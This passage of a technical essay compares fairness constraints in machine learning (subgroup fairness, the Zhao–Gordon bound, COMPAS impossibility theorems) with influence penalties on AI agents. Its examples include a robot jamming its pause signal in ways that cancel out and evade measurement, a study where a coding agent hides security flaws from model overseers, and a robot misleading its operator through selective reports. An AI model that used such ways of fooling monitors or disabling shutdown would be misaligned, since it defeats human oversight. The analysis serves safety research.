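A dependence can also escape a perfect estimator if the designer asks about averages. Kearns and colleagues (2018), whose work Madras and colleagues cite, studied fairness among small subgroups. A rule can satisfy a criterion for each protected attribute taken alone and violate it for combinations of them. Suppose a lender has 400 applicants and makes these decisions:

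| | Women approved | Men approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Group 2 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | |

Demographic parity holds exactly for group and sex separately, but the lender refuses every man in Group 1 and every woman in Group 2. Testing every combination of attributes would reveal this, but it soon becomes impractical. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have more than a million combinations, most of which would be empty in any real set of applicants.

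An agent's influence can cancel in the same way. Suppose the operator now sends a pause signal every minute on one of two radio channels, chosen by a fair coin. The robot can jam only one channel at a time and tosses its own coin to choose which. Let S be the operator's channel and D the channel the robot jams. The signal gets through (Z = 1) when S and D differ.

Whichever channel the robot jams, the signal gets through half the time. The entropies of D and Z are 1 bit each and their joint entropy is 2 bits, so their mutual information, I(D;Z), is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. In the minutes when the operator uses channel 1, jamming channel 1 always blocks the signal and jamming channel 2 never does, so D determines Z and their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The same is true when the operator uses channel 2, so the conditional mutual information, I(D;Z | S), is 1 bit.

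Forcing the robot's action doesn't solve this on its own. If we make the robot jam channel 1 one day and channel 2 the next, half the signals get through each day. The influence shows up only if we look at each channel separately, or compare jamming with leaving both channels alone.

Suppose next that the robot can detect which channel the operator is using, and that training rewards it for staying unpaused. It gradually learns to jam that channel.

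| How often the robot jams the operator's channel | Signals that get through | I(D;Z) | I(D;Z given S) | Effect of switching the jammed channel, for a given S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100 points |
| 90% | 10% | 0 bits | 0.47 bits | 100 points |
| 100% | 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100 points |

A penalty on I(D;Z) would be zero for this robot at every stage, because the robot jams both channels equally often and equally well. A measure that takes the channel into account detects influence at first, but it also falls to zero as the robot stops making mistakes, because the robot's action then never varies within a channel. Only an experiment that forces the robot to take each action while the operator uses the same channel shows the full effect at every stage.

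Few real agents would have effects that cancel exactly, so some influence would usually show up in the average. But opposing effects could still cancel at least partly. For example, a recommender that pushes half its users towards one political party and half towards another can leave the average opinion unchanged.

### Estimators that learn from the agent

The removal papers deal with fixed data, not with agents, so their lessons for influence penalties have to be inferred. Madras and colleagues' bound does carry over to an experiment in which an experimenter forces one of two actions at random and an adversary guesses which it was, seeing only what then happened to the protected state. By the same proof, the best adversary's score limits how much the choice of action can change the probability of any yes-or-no event in that record, such as a signal getting through. In the jamming example,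 the adversary would also have to know the operator's channel.

During training, however, an influence penalty typically relies on an estimator that learns from the agent's own behavior. Rare actions cause the same trouble as rare words. If a robot tampers in one minute out of 1,000, a log of 10,000 minutes contains about ten examples, and an estimator may treat them as noise. The log is also skewed toward the actions the current policy takes most often. When Akbari and colleagues deliberately skewed the data in one experiment, removing race reduced accuracy on the main task more than it did without the skew. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence.

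A penalty is more likely to miss an agent's influence when that influence raises the agent's reward. In Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data, the encoder leaked race even though race didn't help predict a tweet's sentiment. When 80 percent of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group, race became useful for prediction, and leakage despite adversarial training rose from 56.0 to 60.6 percent. With larger adversaries, it rose further, to as much as 69.4 percent. The same problem arises when an agent can gain by tampering, because any influence the estimator misses can raise the reward without raising the penalty. In Cundy and Ermon's particle task and Uesato and colleagues' experiment with a tampering detector, estimators used in training missed what they were meant to detect.

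### An independence penalty on the reward model

Developers of language models have used a similar penalty on the reward itself. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and developers then train the language model to earn a high reward. If people tend to prefer longer or more flattering responses, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call their remedy a causal reward model. It minimizes

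(preference loss) + λ · (differences in the distribution of rewards across values of the irrelevant feature)

For a feature with many values, such as length, responses are sorted into bins and every pair of bins is compared. An unconditional version compares the bins across all responses, which corresponds to the fairness criterion of independence. A conditional version compares them separately within preferred responses and within rejected responses, which corresponds to separation.

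To test it, they built a dataset in which the user suggests the correct answer but is unsure of it. They began the preferred response with "Yes, you are right." in 80 percent of cases and the rejected response with it in the rest. They trained Llama-3 8B, a small language model, with each reward model and drew 50 responses to every test question. The table gives the share of questions for which all 50 responses contained the phrase.

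| Reward model | Questions with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

One likely reason for the difference is that preferred responses contain the phrase four times as often as rejected ones. An accurate reward is therefore higher on average for responses with the phrase, which conflicts with full independence but not with the conditional requirement. But the conditional version was less accurate than the ordinary reward model at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, scoring 55 to 69 percent compared with 70 to 78 percent.

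A lower average score can also hide an increase for one protected variable. In a test of implicit discrimination, the conditional penalty lowered the average score across race, gender and age, but the score for gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264.

Wang and colleagues want a reward that would stay the same if only the irrelevant feature changed. They note that independence between the reward and the feature is necessary for this but not sufficient. Suppose half of all responses earn 1 point and half earn 0, and adding an irrelevant phrase swaps their scores. The penalty is zero because the distribution of rewards is the same with and without the phrase, yet adding the phrase changes every reward.

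This method shields the reward from features that shouldn't matter, but it doesn't limit the language model's influence on the world. A model trained on such a reward could still change a user's opinions or tamper with the reward program without increasing the penalty.

### Testing a zero

After training, a designer can freeze the policy and train new estimators from scratch. It is better to try several estimator designs and report the highest reading, as Akbari and colleagues do. Paul and colleagues also ran their classifier on shuffled labels, which shows what reading to expect when there is nothing to find. Even with these checks, a low reading doesn't prove that no influence remains. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) treat the leakage they measure as a lower bound, since a better attacker might recover more.

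The result also depends on where the designer measures. The 2018 team balanced a set of photographs so that each activity showed as many men as women. An attacker could then guess gender correctly only 54 percent of the time from the activity labels, but 75 percent of the time from the outputs of a model trained on those photographs. For an agent, this means testing the trained policy itself, because a good result on the training data is weak evidence about the policy.

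The tests should include contexts not used in training, such as other warehouses, shifts and operators. The estimator should receive the context as an input so that it can detect effects that cancel out when averaged across contexts, and the designer should check the largest effect in any context as well as the mean. This takes a lot of data. Suppose a signal normally gets through half the time and the designer tries each of two actions 100 times in one context. Chance alone will typically shift the measured difference between the actions by about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 trials of each action, this falls to about 2 points, but testing 20 contexts then takes 40,000 trials. The largest of the 20 differences will also tend to be partly due to chance, so the designer should repeat that test with new trials.

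The actions the designer forces in each context should include any form of tampering the agent has stopped using or never tried, as well as leaving the protected state alone.

Finally, at least one estimator should not be used in training. In each round of removing gender information, Iskander and colleagues trained a new classifier and then left it unable to predict gender. A different type of nonlinear classifier, not used in the removal, still identified gender 70 percent of the time.

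## What does the constraint cost in performance?

A constraint that removes a dependence can also make a lender's decisions less accurate or lower an agent's return. A theorem gives the minimum number of mistakes under demographic parity. The return lost to an influence penalty depends on how much the agent could have gained by influencing protected variables, which a designer may not know in advance.

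### The minimum error under equal approval rates

Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants in Group 1 would repay a loan, but only 20 of the 100 in Group 2 would. These shares are the groups' base rates. Even a lender that knew who would repay could not approve the same share of each group without making mistakes.

| Approved in each group | Fewest errors in Group 1 | Fewest errors in Group 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
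| 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that every decision rule satisfying demographic parity obeys

Err₁ + Err₂ ≥ |b₁ − b₂|

where b₁ and b₂ are the base rates, and Err₁ and Err₂ are the shares of each group about whom the lender is wrong.

The proof has two steps. Within a group, each mistake moves the number of approvals at most one away from the number of people who would repay, so the group's error rate is at least the distance between its approval rate and its base rate. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same approval rate, p, so if their base rates are b₁ and b₂, their error rates add up to at least |b₁ − p| + |p − b₂|. This sum is at least |b₁ − b₂|, because the distance from b₁ to b₂ through p can't be shorter than the direct distance.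 With base rates of 60 and 20 percent, the error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 20 percent or more.

If the base rates are equal, the bound is zero and the theorem places no limit on accuracy. The bound also shrinks if the lender needs only approximate parity. In this example, allowing a 10-point gap in approval rates lowers the bound from 40 points to 30, and allowing a 40-point gap lowers it to zero. The theorem doesn't apply to separation, because a lender that made no mistakes would satisfy it.

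The bound applies to total error, so it doesn't show how much parity increases a model's error. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on American census data to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0 percent of the men and 11.3 percent of the women did. Under exact parity, the error rates for men and women would have to sum to at least 19.7 points, but an ordinary network's already summed to 27.5. Training against an adversary that tried to predict sex cut the gap in positive predictions from 18.9 points to 3.2, while the overall error rate rose only from 15.7 to 16.6 percent. Giving the adversary ten times as much weight narrowed the gap by only another 0.4 points and raised the error rate to 20.1 percent.

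A low overall error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one group. If Group 2 made up only 5 percent of applicants, a lender with perfect knowledge could approve 60 percent of each group and be wrong about 2 percent of all applicants. All the mistakes would be in Group 2, where 40 percent of applicants would receive loans they could not repay.

### When the cost is small

The cost also depends on whose decisions change. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, work out the best rule for a lender that trades accuracy against the gap in approval rates. It approves an applicant when

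chance of repaying > cutoff + λ · (chance of being in the favored group − reference level)

The favored group is the one the lender would otherwise approve more often. The rule raises the approval threshold for applicants who seem, from their files, to belong to that group and lowers it for everyone else.

The constraint reduces accuracy only when it changes a decision, and the loss grows with the distance between that applicant's chance of repaying and the ordinary cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 50 percent. Refusing someone with a 52 percent chance of repaying adds 0.04 expected errors, because refusing is wrong 52 percent of the time and approving would have been wrong 48 percent of the time. Refusing someone with a 95 percent chance adds 0.90 expected errors.

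The loss is therefore small when the changes fall on borderline applicants. Menon and Williamson find that it is smaller still when likelihood of repaying is only weakly related to group, or when applicants' files reveal little about group. They also prove that the loss is convex when fairness is measured by the difference in approval rates, so each further reduction of the same size in that difference lowers performance by at least as much as the one before.

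### Accuracy on biased records

All these calculations assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study what happens when the outcomes recorded for one group are wrong. In their model, some of that group's successes are missing from the training data or appear as failures.

Suppose 90 people in Group 2 have strong applications, and 60 of them would repay. The lender should approve all 90. But its records are missing two thirds of the people who repaid, leaving 20 repayments and 30 defaults.

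| Decision on the 90 people | Errors in the surviving records | Errors among the actual people |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 20 of 50 | 60 of 90 |
| Approve everyone | 30 of 50 | 30 of 90 |

A lender that trusts these records refuses everyone. If a fairness constraint made it approve everyone instead, the records would show 10 more errors, but the lender would actually make 30 fewer.

Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity, the half of separation that requires equal true positive rates, can correct this kind of bias. Under that constraint, a lender that refused everyone in Group 2 would also have to refuse everyone in Group 1. The lender would then make many errors on Group 1's records, which are reliable and more numerous. If Group 2 makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the most accurate rule that satisfies equal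 opportunity on the biased data is the best rule for the real population. This holds no matter how many of Group 2's successes are missing or mislabeled, as long as some remain.

Demographic parity doesn't have this advantage. Suppose half of each group would repay, the lender can tell exactly who, and half of Group 2's repayers are missing from the data. The correct rule then approves half of Group 1's records but only a third of Group 2's, so the lender has to abandon the correct rule to satisfy parity.

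The proof assumes that the best rules approve the same share of each group and are wrong equally often in each. The true base rates are therefore equal, and Zhao and Gordon's bound is zero. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution whose most accurate rule is fair and robust.

Cofone (2025), in a draft called *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, goes further and denies that any general tradeoff exists, because accuracy depends on which outcome someone chose to predict. A hiring model might predict how closely a candidate resembles current employees when the company wants to know who will do the job well. This is a good reason to distrust many measured losses in accuracy, but it doesn't refute Zhao and Gordon. Their theorem holds for any outcome on which the base rates differ, so if they differ on the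 outcome that matters, parity does reduce accuracy.

### Losses in practice

The losses that researchers have measured range from almost nothing to 16 percentage points. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost none in four programs that could help only a limited number of people, schools or buildings:

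- mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, for 500 people at risk of going to jail
- housing inspections in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 school projects on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose

The researchers compared recall, the share of people in need whom a program reaches. Before any correction, recall in the Kansas program was about 50 percent higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among students in El Salvador was as large as 250 percent. They gave each group its own cutoff, chosen on past data to equalize recall without selecting more people, and then tested the cutoffs on later data. The disparities shrank substantially. Precision, the share of those selected who needed help, changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any program.

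These results don't conflict with Zhao and Gordon's theorem, because equal recall is a form of equal opportunity and doesn't require equal selection rates. The losses are small, probably because lengthening one group's list by a few names and shortening another's mostly swaps borderline cases, for which Menon and Williamson's formula gives the smallest loss.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested demographic parity itself and reported larger losses. The study covers eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm lending, using seven independent data sources. It uses a standard tool that sets a separate cutoff for each group after training. On data about which law students pass the bar exam, three types of model reduced the gap between racial groups by nearly the same amount but lost very different amounts of performance.

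| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 32.9 points | 1.0 points | 14.8 points |
| Random forest | 33.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Gradient boosting | 34.2 points | 1.4 points | 15.9 points |

Narla could calculate the loss of accuracy in five of the eight evaluations. It was between 7.1 and 13.3 points on healthcare data, and 3.5 points or less on criminal justice and income data. These figures don't isolate the effect of parity, because the tool also changed the goal. The original models used a default cutoff, while the tool chose cutoffs to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome. Nobody ran a model with the new goal and no constraint, which would have helped separate the two effects.

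The constraint didn't always improve fairness. It narrowed the gap for 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a gap above 20 points, and widened it for 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points. Most of the failures in the first set came from tiny groups. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 test records, the gap narrowed for 13 of the 14.

In one of the lending evaluations, a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the constraint was applied, the ratio was close to 1, but the model reached it by predicting default for about 40 percent of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4 percent. The true default rate was 20 percent.

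### The price of influence

An influence penalty works like a price. Suppose that influencing protected state would raise an agent's return by ΔG, and that the penalty measures this influence as c. The agent loses λc by doing it, so the penalty deters the agent only if

λc > ΔG

In the ice cream example, pushing the person off the short path raises the agent's return from 1 point to 10, so ΔG is 9. If the push counts as one unit of influence, λ has to exceed 9, so a weight of 11 deters the push. But if the ice cream at the end of the short path becomes worth 20 points, pushing gains 19, and a weight of 11 no longer deters it, because 20 − 11 = 9 is still better than 1.

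The path-specific objective depends less on how much the ice cream is worth. With the person's position held fixed, the short path scores 0 whether the ice cream is worth 10 points or 1,000, so the agent still takes the long path. But this works only if the simulation completely excludes the effect of pushing on the person's position. Suppose a modeling error gives pushing a 5 percent chance of clearing the path in the simulation. If the ice cream is worth 10 points, pushing scores 0.5, which is less than the long path's 1 point. If it is worth more than 20 points, pushing scores higher than the long path, so the agent's choice again depends on the ice cream's value.

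When the estimator underestimates the agent's influence, the designer has to increase the penalty weight λ to compensate. If it detects only a tenth of the influence, λ has to be ten times as high, and if it detects none, no weight is high enough.

A high weight can also reduce performance, because useful actions can affect protected state too. Suppose the warehouse robot can take any of the following actions, their gains add up, and the penalty for each is based on how much it would lower the chance of a pause.

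| Action | Gain per hour | Measured influence | Robot stops when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the pause receiver | 5 points | 0.5 | 10 |
| Mop up spills | 2 points | 0.1 | 20 |
| Clear clutter from the aisles | 1 point | 0.2 | 5 |

At λ = 12, the robot leaves the receiver alone and still mops, but it stops clearing clutter. No value of λ would prevent the tampering without also losing some useful work, because clearing clutter brings less return per unit of influence than blocking the receiver does. Menon and Williamson analyze classifiers, but their rule has the same structure. The lender changes a decision when the penalty is larger than the distance between an applicant's chance of repaying and the cutoff. In both cases, the constraint reduces performance only slightly if the decisions it changes were worth little.

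The price condition also limits how much return a penalty can cost. Let G₀ and C₀ be the return and measured influence of the best policy without a penalty, and G_λ and C_λ those of the best policy with one. The second policy scores at least as well as the first on the penalized objective, so G_λ − λC_λ ≥ G₀ − λC₀. Rearranging this gives

G₀ − G_λ ≤ λ(C₀ − C_λ)

At λ = 12, the robot gives up 6 points an hour, and the formula gives a maximum loss of 12 × 0.7 = 8.4. Zhao and Gordon's theorem gives a minimum loss instead.

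### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati call their method for setting λ during deployment Calibrated Collective Oversight. At each step, the main agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default, and gives each a utility score. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and for the default. The system carries out the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty.

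It then observes a loss, ℓ, between 0 for a harmless result and 1 for a bad one, and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + s · (ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will accept, and s is a step size. With α = 0.05 and s = 0.3, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless steps to reverse the increase from one bad outcome.

The guarantee relies on the same price condition. Overman and Bayati define a critical weight, λ̄, as the largest ratio of utility gain to measured penalty for any action in any state. At or above λ̄, which would be 20 for the robot in the table, the agent always takes the default. They assume that the default is harmless, so λ can't climb far beyond λ̄. If it starts at λ₀, the average loss over the first n steps is at most

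α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/s + 1)/n

The second term shrinks as n grows, so the long-run rate of bad outcomes is no higher than α, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

In the ice cream example, this method would eventually raise a weight that had become too low. But if λ started at 11 and had to exceed 19, the agent would push 29 people into the river first. After that, it would push someone in about once in every 20 attempts, because the designer accepted a rate of 5 percent. A larger step size would shorten the first phase but would not change the long-run rate.

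Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each issue, a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough patch, a medium one and a minimal one. The minimal patch was the default. About half the time, the agent was instructed to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch.

| Setting | Patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
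|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but at the 5 percent target the system solved half as many issues as it did without a penalty. Some of that loss was avoidable. If flawed and clean patches solve issues equally often, a selector that took every clean thorough patch and otherwise used the minimal one would have solved about 20 percent of the issues without letting through any planted flaws. The overseers could not tell flawed patches from clean ones well enough to do that. In a text adventure game, by contrast, a 15 percent target cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no loss of reward.

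Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run rate. It also needs to observe the losses. Random observation errors average out, but an agent that concealed its tampering would bias them in one direction. If observers noticed only half of the bad outcomes, the method would hold the observed rate at 5 percent while the true rate was about 10 percent. An agent that permanently disabled its pause switch on the first day would have done the damage before λ could rise.

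### Return the designer never wanted

When a constraint lowers an agent's return, the designer may never have wanted the agent to earn some of what it lost. Farquhar and colleagues say the path-specific agent's low return in the ice cream example is "not a mistake", because the reward function leaves out something the designer cares about. Once the designer deducts 11 points for pushing, the agent's apparent loss of 9 points becomes a gain of 2.

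The lender's biased records similarly made a better rule appear to make more errors. But some losses are real. The warehouse robot gives up 6 points an hour at λ = 12, of which 5 came from blocking the receiver and 1 came from clearing clutter, which the designer wanted. To tell the two kinds of loss apart, a designer needs a measure of performance that the agent isn't trained on, like the hidden score in Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. A lender needs outcomes that the old bias has not distorted, which it could collect by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse.

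Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Overman and Bayati prove a minimum loss of return comparable to Zhao and Gordon's minimum error. No minimum above zero could hold in every environment, because in some the best policy never affects protected state. A useful theorem would need a quantity to replace the difference in base rates, which a lender with reliable records can calculate before training a model. For an agent, the corresponding quantity is the gain from tampering, which depends on what the agent can do and can grow as it learns.

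## Which requirements cannot all be met at once?

When base rates differ, demographic parity forces a lender to make mistakes, and a useful but imperfect model can satisfy at most one of independence, separation and sufficiency. One conflict between influence constraints is just as strict, because an agent can't inform its overseer without affecting what the overseer believes. Other tensions depend on how the designer words the constraints, and one is still a conjecture.

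### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared these scores with later arrest records in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

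| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low-risk score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS tool was biased against black defendants, because its mistakes tended to overstate the risk they posed and understate the risk posed by white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for both groups. ProPublica measured separation and Northpointe measured a form of sufficiency, so they could both be right about the numbers.

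The dispute doesn't depend on the processing error that *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found. The error had raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting it changed the precision but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's criterion made the disparity ProPublica found unavoidable. In any group with base rate p, the false positive rate (FPR), false negative rate (FNR) and precision (PPV, for positive predictive value) satisfy

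FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR)·p·N as future reoffenders. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, since PPV is the share of flags that are correct. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)·N people who don't reoffend gives the formula.

If two groups have different base rates p but the same precision and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, because p/(1 − p) is the only term that differs. The invented groups below have 100 people each and base rates of 50 and 30 percent.

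| | Reoffend, flagged | Reoffend, missed | Don't reoffend, flagged | Don't reoffend, not flagged | Precision | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Group 2 | 21 | 9 | 9 | 61 | 70% | 30% | 13% |

The same calculation shows how much of the COMPAS disparity comes from the base rates. Across all defendants, the tool's precision was 61 percent and its false negative rate 37 percent. If both figures had held for each group, the false positive rate would still have been 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants.

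The disparity can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer penalty. If the rating added 12 months and the false positive rates matched those in the COMPAS data, black defendants would receive penalties averaging 2.6 months longer than white defendants, among those who were not going to reoffend. The base rates are also arrest rates, which may differ from crime rates.

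### The conflict for scores

The identity applies to yes-or-no predictions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem for probability scores. The three requirements are calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

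We can prove this in a few lines. Let b be a group's base rate, y the average score of its reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

b·y + (1 − b)·x = b, which gives x = b/(1 − b) · (1 − y)

Suppose a calibrated score gives reoffenders the same average score, y, in both groups. If y is below 1, the average score of non-reoffenders, x, must be higher in the group with the higher base rate. For example, with base rates of 50 and 30 percent and y = 0.7, x is 0.30 in the first group and 0.13 in the second, the same as the false positive rates in the table. If y is 1, x is 0 in both groups and the score is perfect.

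*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* points out that the theorem applies equally to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.

Independence conflicts with sufficiency for a simpler reason. If scores have the same distribution in both groups, and each score implies the same chance of reoffending in both, then the groups must have the same base rate, which is their average chance of reoffending.

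Independence also conflicts with separation. The share of a group that a tool flags is

FPR + b · (TPR − FPR)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. If the tool has a TPR of 70 percent and an FPR of 20 percent in both groups, it flags 45 percent of a group with a base rate of 50 percent and 35 percent of a group with a base rate of 30 percent. The shares match only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, and in that case a flag says nothing about who will reoffend.

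### Coming close on several criteria

These theorems concern exact equality, which few organizations need. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if all three conditions can nearly be met, the data must be close to one of the two exceptions, but their statement of the result doesn't specify how close. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, say that several group criteria cannot hold together in real-world environments "even to an approximation".

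Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, disagree. They first consider a tool that must have similar false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy in both groups. If the base rates differ by Δ and each measure may differ by up to γ, the share of all combinations of FPR and FNR that work is

4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ²

For base rates of 30 and 50 percent and a tolerance of 5 points, this is 75 percent. These three measures don't strictly conflict, which makes the result less surprising. A tool that misclassifies 30 percent of reoffenders and 30 percent of non-reoffenders is 70 percent accurate in every group, whatever its base rate.

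The COMPAS conflict returns when precision replaces accuracy. Bell and colleagues found no formula for this case, so they counted the solutions by computer on a grid of possible values. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many solutions when the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

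But some of those solutions are not very useful. In the invented groups above, suppose the tool flags only 21 people in Group 1 (15 correctly) and 15 in Group 2 (10 correctly). Precision is 71 percent in Group 1 and 67 percent in Group 2, the false negative rates are 70 and 67 percent, and the false positive rates are 12 and 7 percent. Every gap is within 5 points, but the tool now misses about two thirds of reoffenders instead of 30 percent. Keeping precision within 2.5 points of 70 percent and the false negative rate within 2.5 points of 30 percent would leave the false positive rates more than 10 points apart.

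Short lists also helped in Bell and colleagues' experiments on real data. They searched five datasets for lists of people that had at most 70 percent precision and approximately satisfied all three criteria.

- In loan data from Taiwan, where the base rates for women and men were 21 and 24 percent, lists of every size worked.
- In diabetes data from Bangladesh, where the base rates were 90 percent for women and 45 percent for men, a list worked only if it covered 5 to 10 percent of the people.
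- In results from a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban ones, no list worked.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, object that a suitable list of people is not enough, since a real model may be unable to pick them. They instead adjust a trained model's predictions, using separate cutoffs for each group and some random changes. On the COMPAS data, they aimed for gaps of at most 5 points in the first four measures below.

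| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the share flagged | 28 points | 5 points |
| Gap in true positive rates | 27 points | 3 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 19 points | 5 points |
| Gap in precision | 7 points | 7 points |
| Gap in reoffending among people not flagged | 3 points | 15 points |
| Accuracy | 68% | 61% |

The method brought the groups' error rates and the shares flagged close together, but the groups now differed in the one measure it did not constrain, which was how often a low-risk prediction was correct. In another experiment, on American income data, Jiang and Dobriban added that measure to the constraints, along with precision and true positive rates, and allowed gaps of up to 10 points. Accuracy fell from 78 to 57 percent, and the gap in false positive rates grew from 9 to 57 points.

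Anthis and colleagues' statement is therefore too strong when only a few chosen criteria must be met, to within several points. But a designer who reports only those criteria may have moved the disparity to one that isn't reported. A model can also avoid the conflict by deciding only a set of cases in which the groups' base rates match and passing the rest to a person, but the conflict remains in the cases that person decides.

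### Informing an overseer without influencing them

A designer might want a robot to leave its overseer's beliefs alone and also to keep the overseer informed. Suppose the operator of the warehouse robot has no cameras and learns about damage only from the robot's reports. Let F be whether the robot damaged anything during a shift, M its report and B what the operator then believes. If B must be independent of M, the operator learns nothing about F:

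P(B=b, F=f) = Σₘ P(M=m) · P(F=f | M=m) · P(B=b | M=m)
= P(B=b) · Σₘ P(M=m) · P(F=f | M=m)
= P(B=b) · P(F=f)

The first line holds because the report is the operator's only source about F. The second holds because B is required to be independent of M, so P(B=b | M=m) equals P(B=b). The last line shows that B and F are independent, so the operator's beliefs are no more accurate than they would be without any reports. This theorem follows directly from the definitions, not from any of the fairness or safety papers.

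A ban on influence leads to the same result. If a robot always reports "no damage", its report never varies, so it satisfies independence even if the operator believes every report. To exclude this robot, the designer can require the operator's beliefs to be the same whatever report we force the robot to give. But then the operator has to ignore all reports, including honest ones.

Relaxing the requirement helps less here than it does in fairness. The operator's beliefs can't share more information with the damage than with the report (I(B;F) ≤ I(B;M)), so each bit the operator learns about the damage requires at least one bit of dependence between report and belief. Suppose damage happens in half of all shifts and the designer allows 0.1 bits of dependence. An operator guessing whether there was damage will then be wrong at least 31 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin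 toss.

A camera that the robot can't affect would remove the conflict, because the operator would no longer need the report. Without one, the designer has to say which influence is legitimate. The designer could allow only true statements, but the robot could still mislead the operator by leaving out other facts.

### Learning that an agent cannot steer

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, separates kinds of influence more precisely. It considers an agent that learns its reward function from people while acting on what it has learned so far. Such an agent might steer the learning towards a reward that is easy to earn.

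Armstrong and colleagues call the learning process unriggable if no policy can change its expected result. They call it uninfluenceable if it learns about facts that the agent's actions don't alter, so the agent can choose what to find out but can't change the answer. These two requirements don't conflict. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds when the set of possible environments is rich enough.

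A process can be unriggable even when the robot influences its result. Suppose the robot needs to know which of two aisles to clear first, and can ask the operator either "Aisle A first?" or "Aisle B first?". The operator doesn't care, so he tosses a coin to answer yes or no. Aisle A is chosen half the time with either question, so the process is unriggable. But for any given toss, the choice of question determines which aisle is cleared first, so the robot does influence the result. The effects cancel on average, as they did when the robot jammed one of two radio channels. If the robot could see the coin before asking, it could always get the aisle it preferred, and the process would be riggable.

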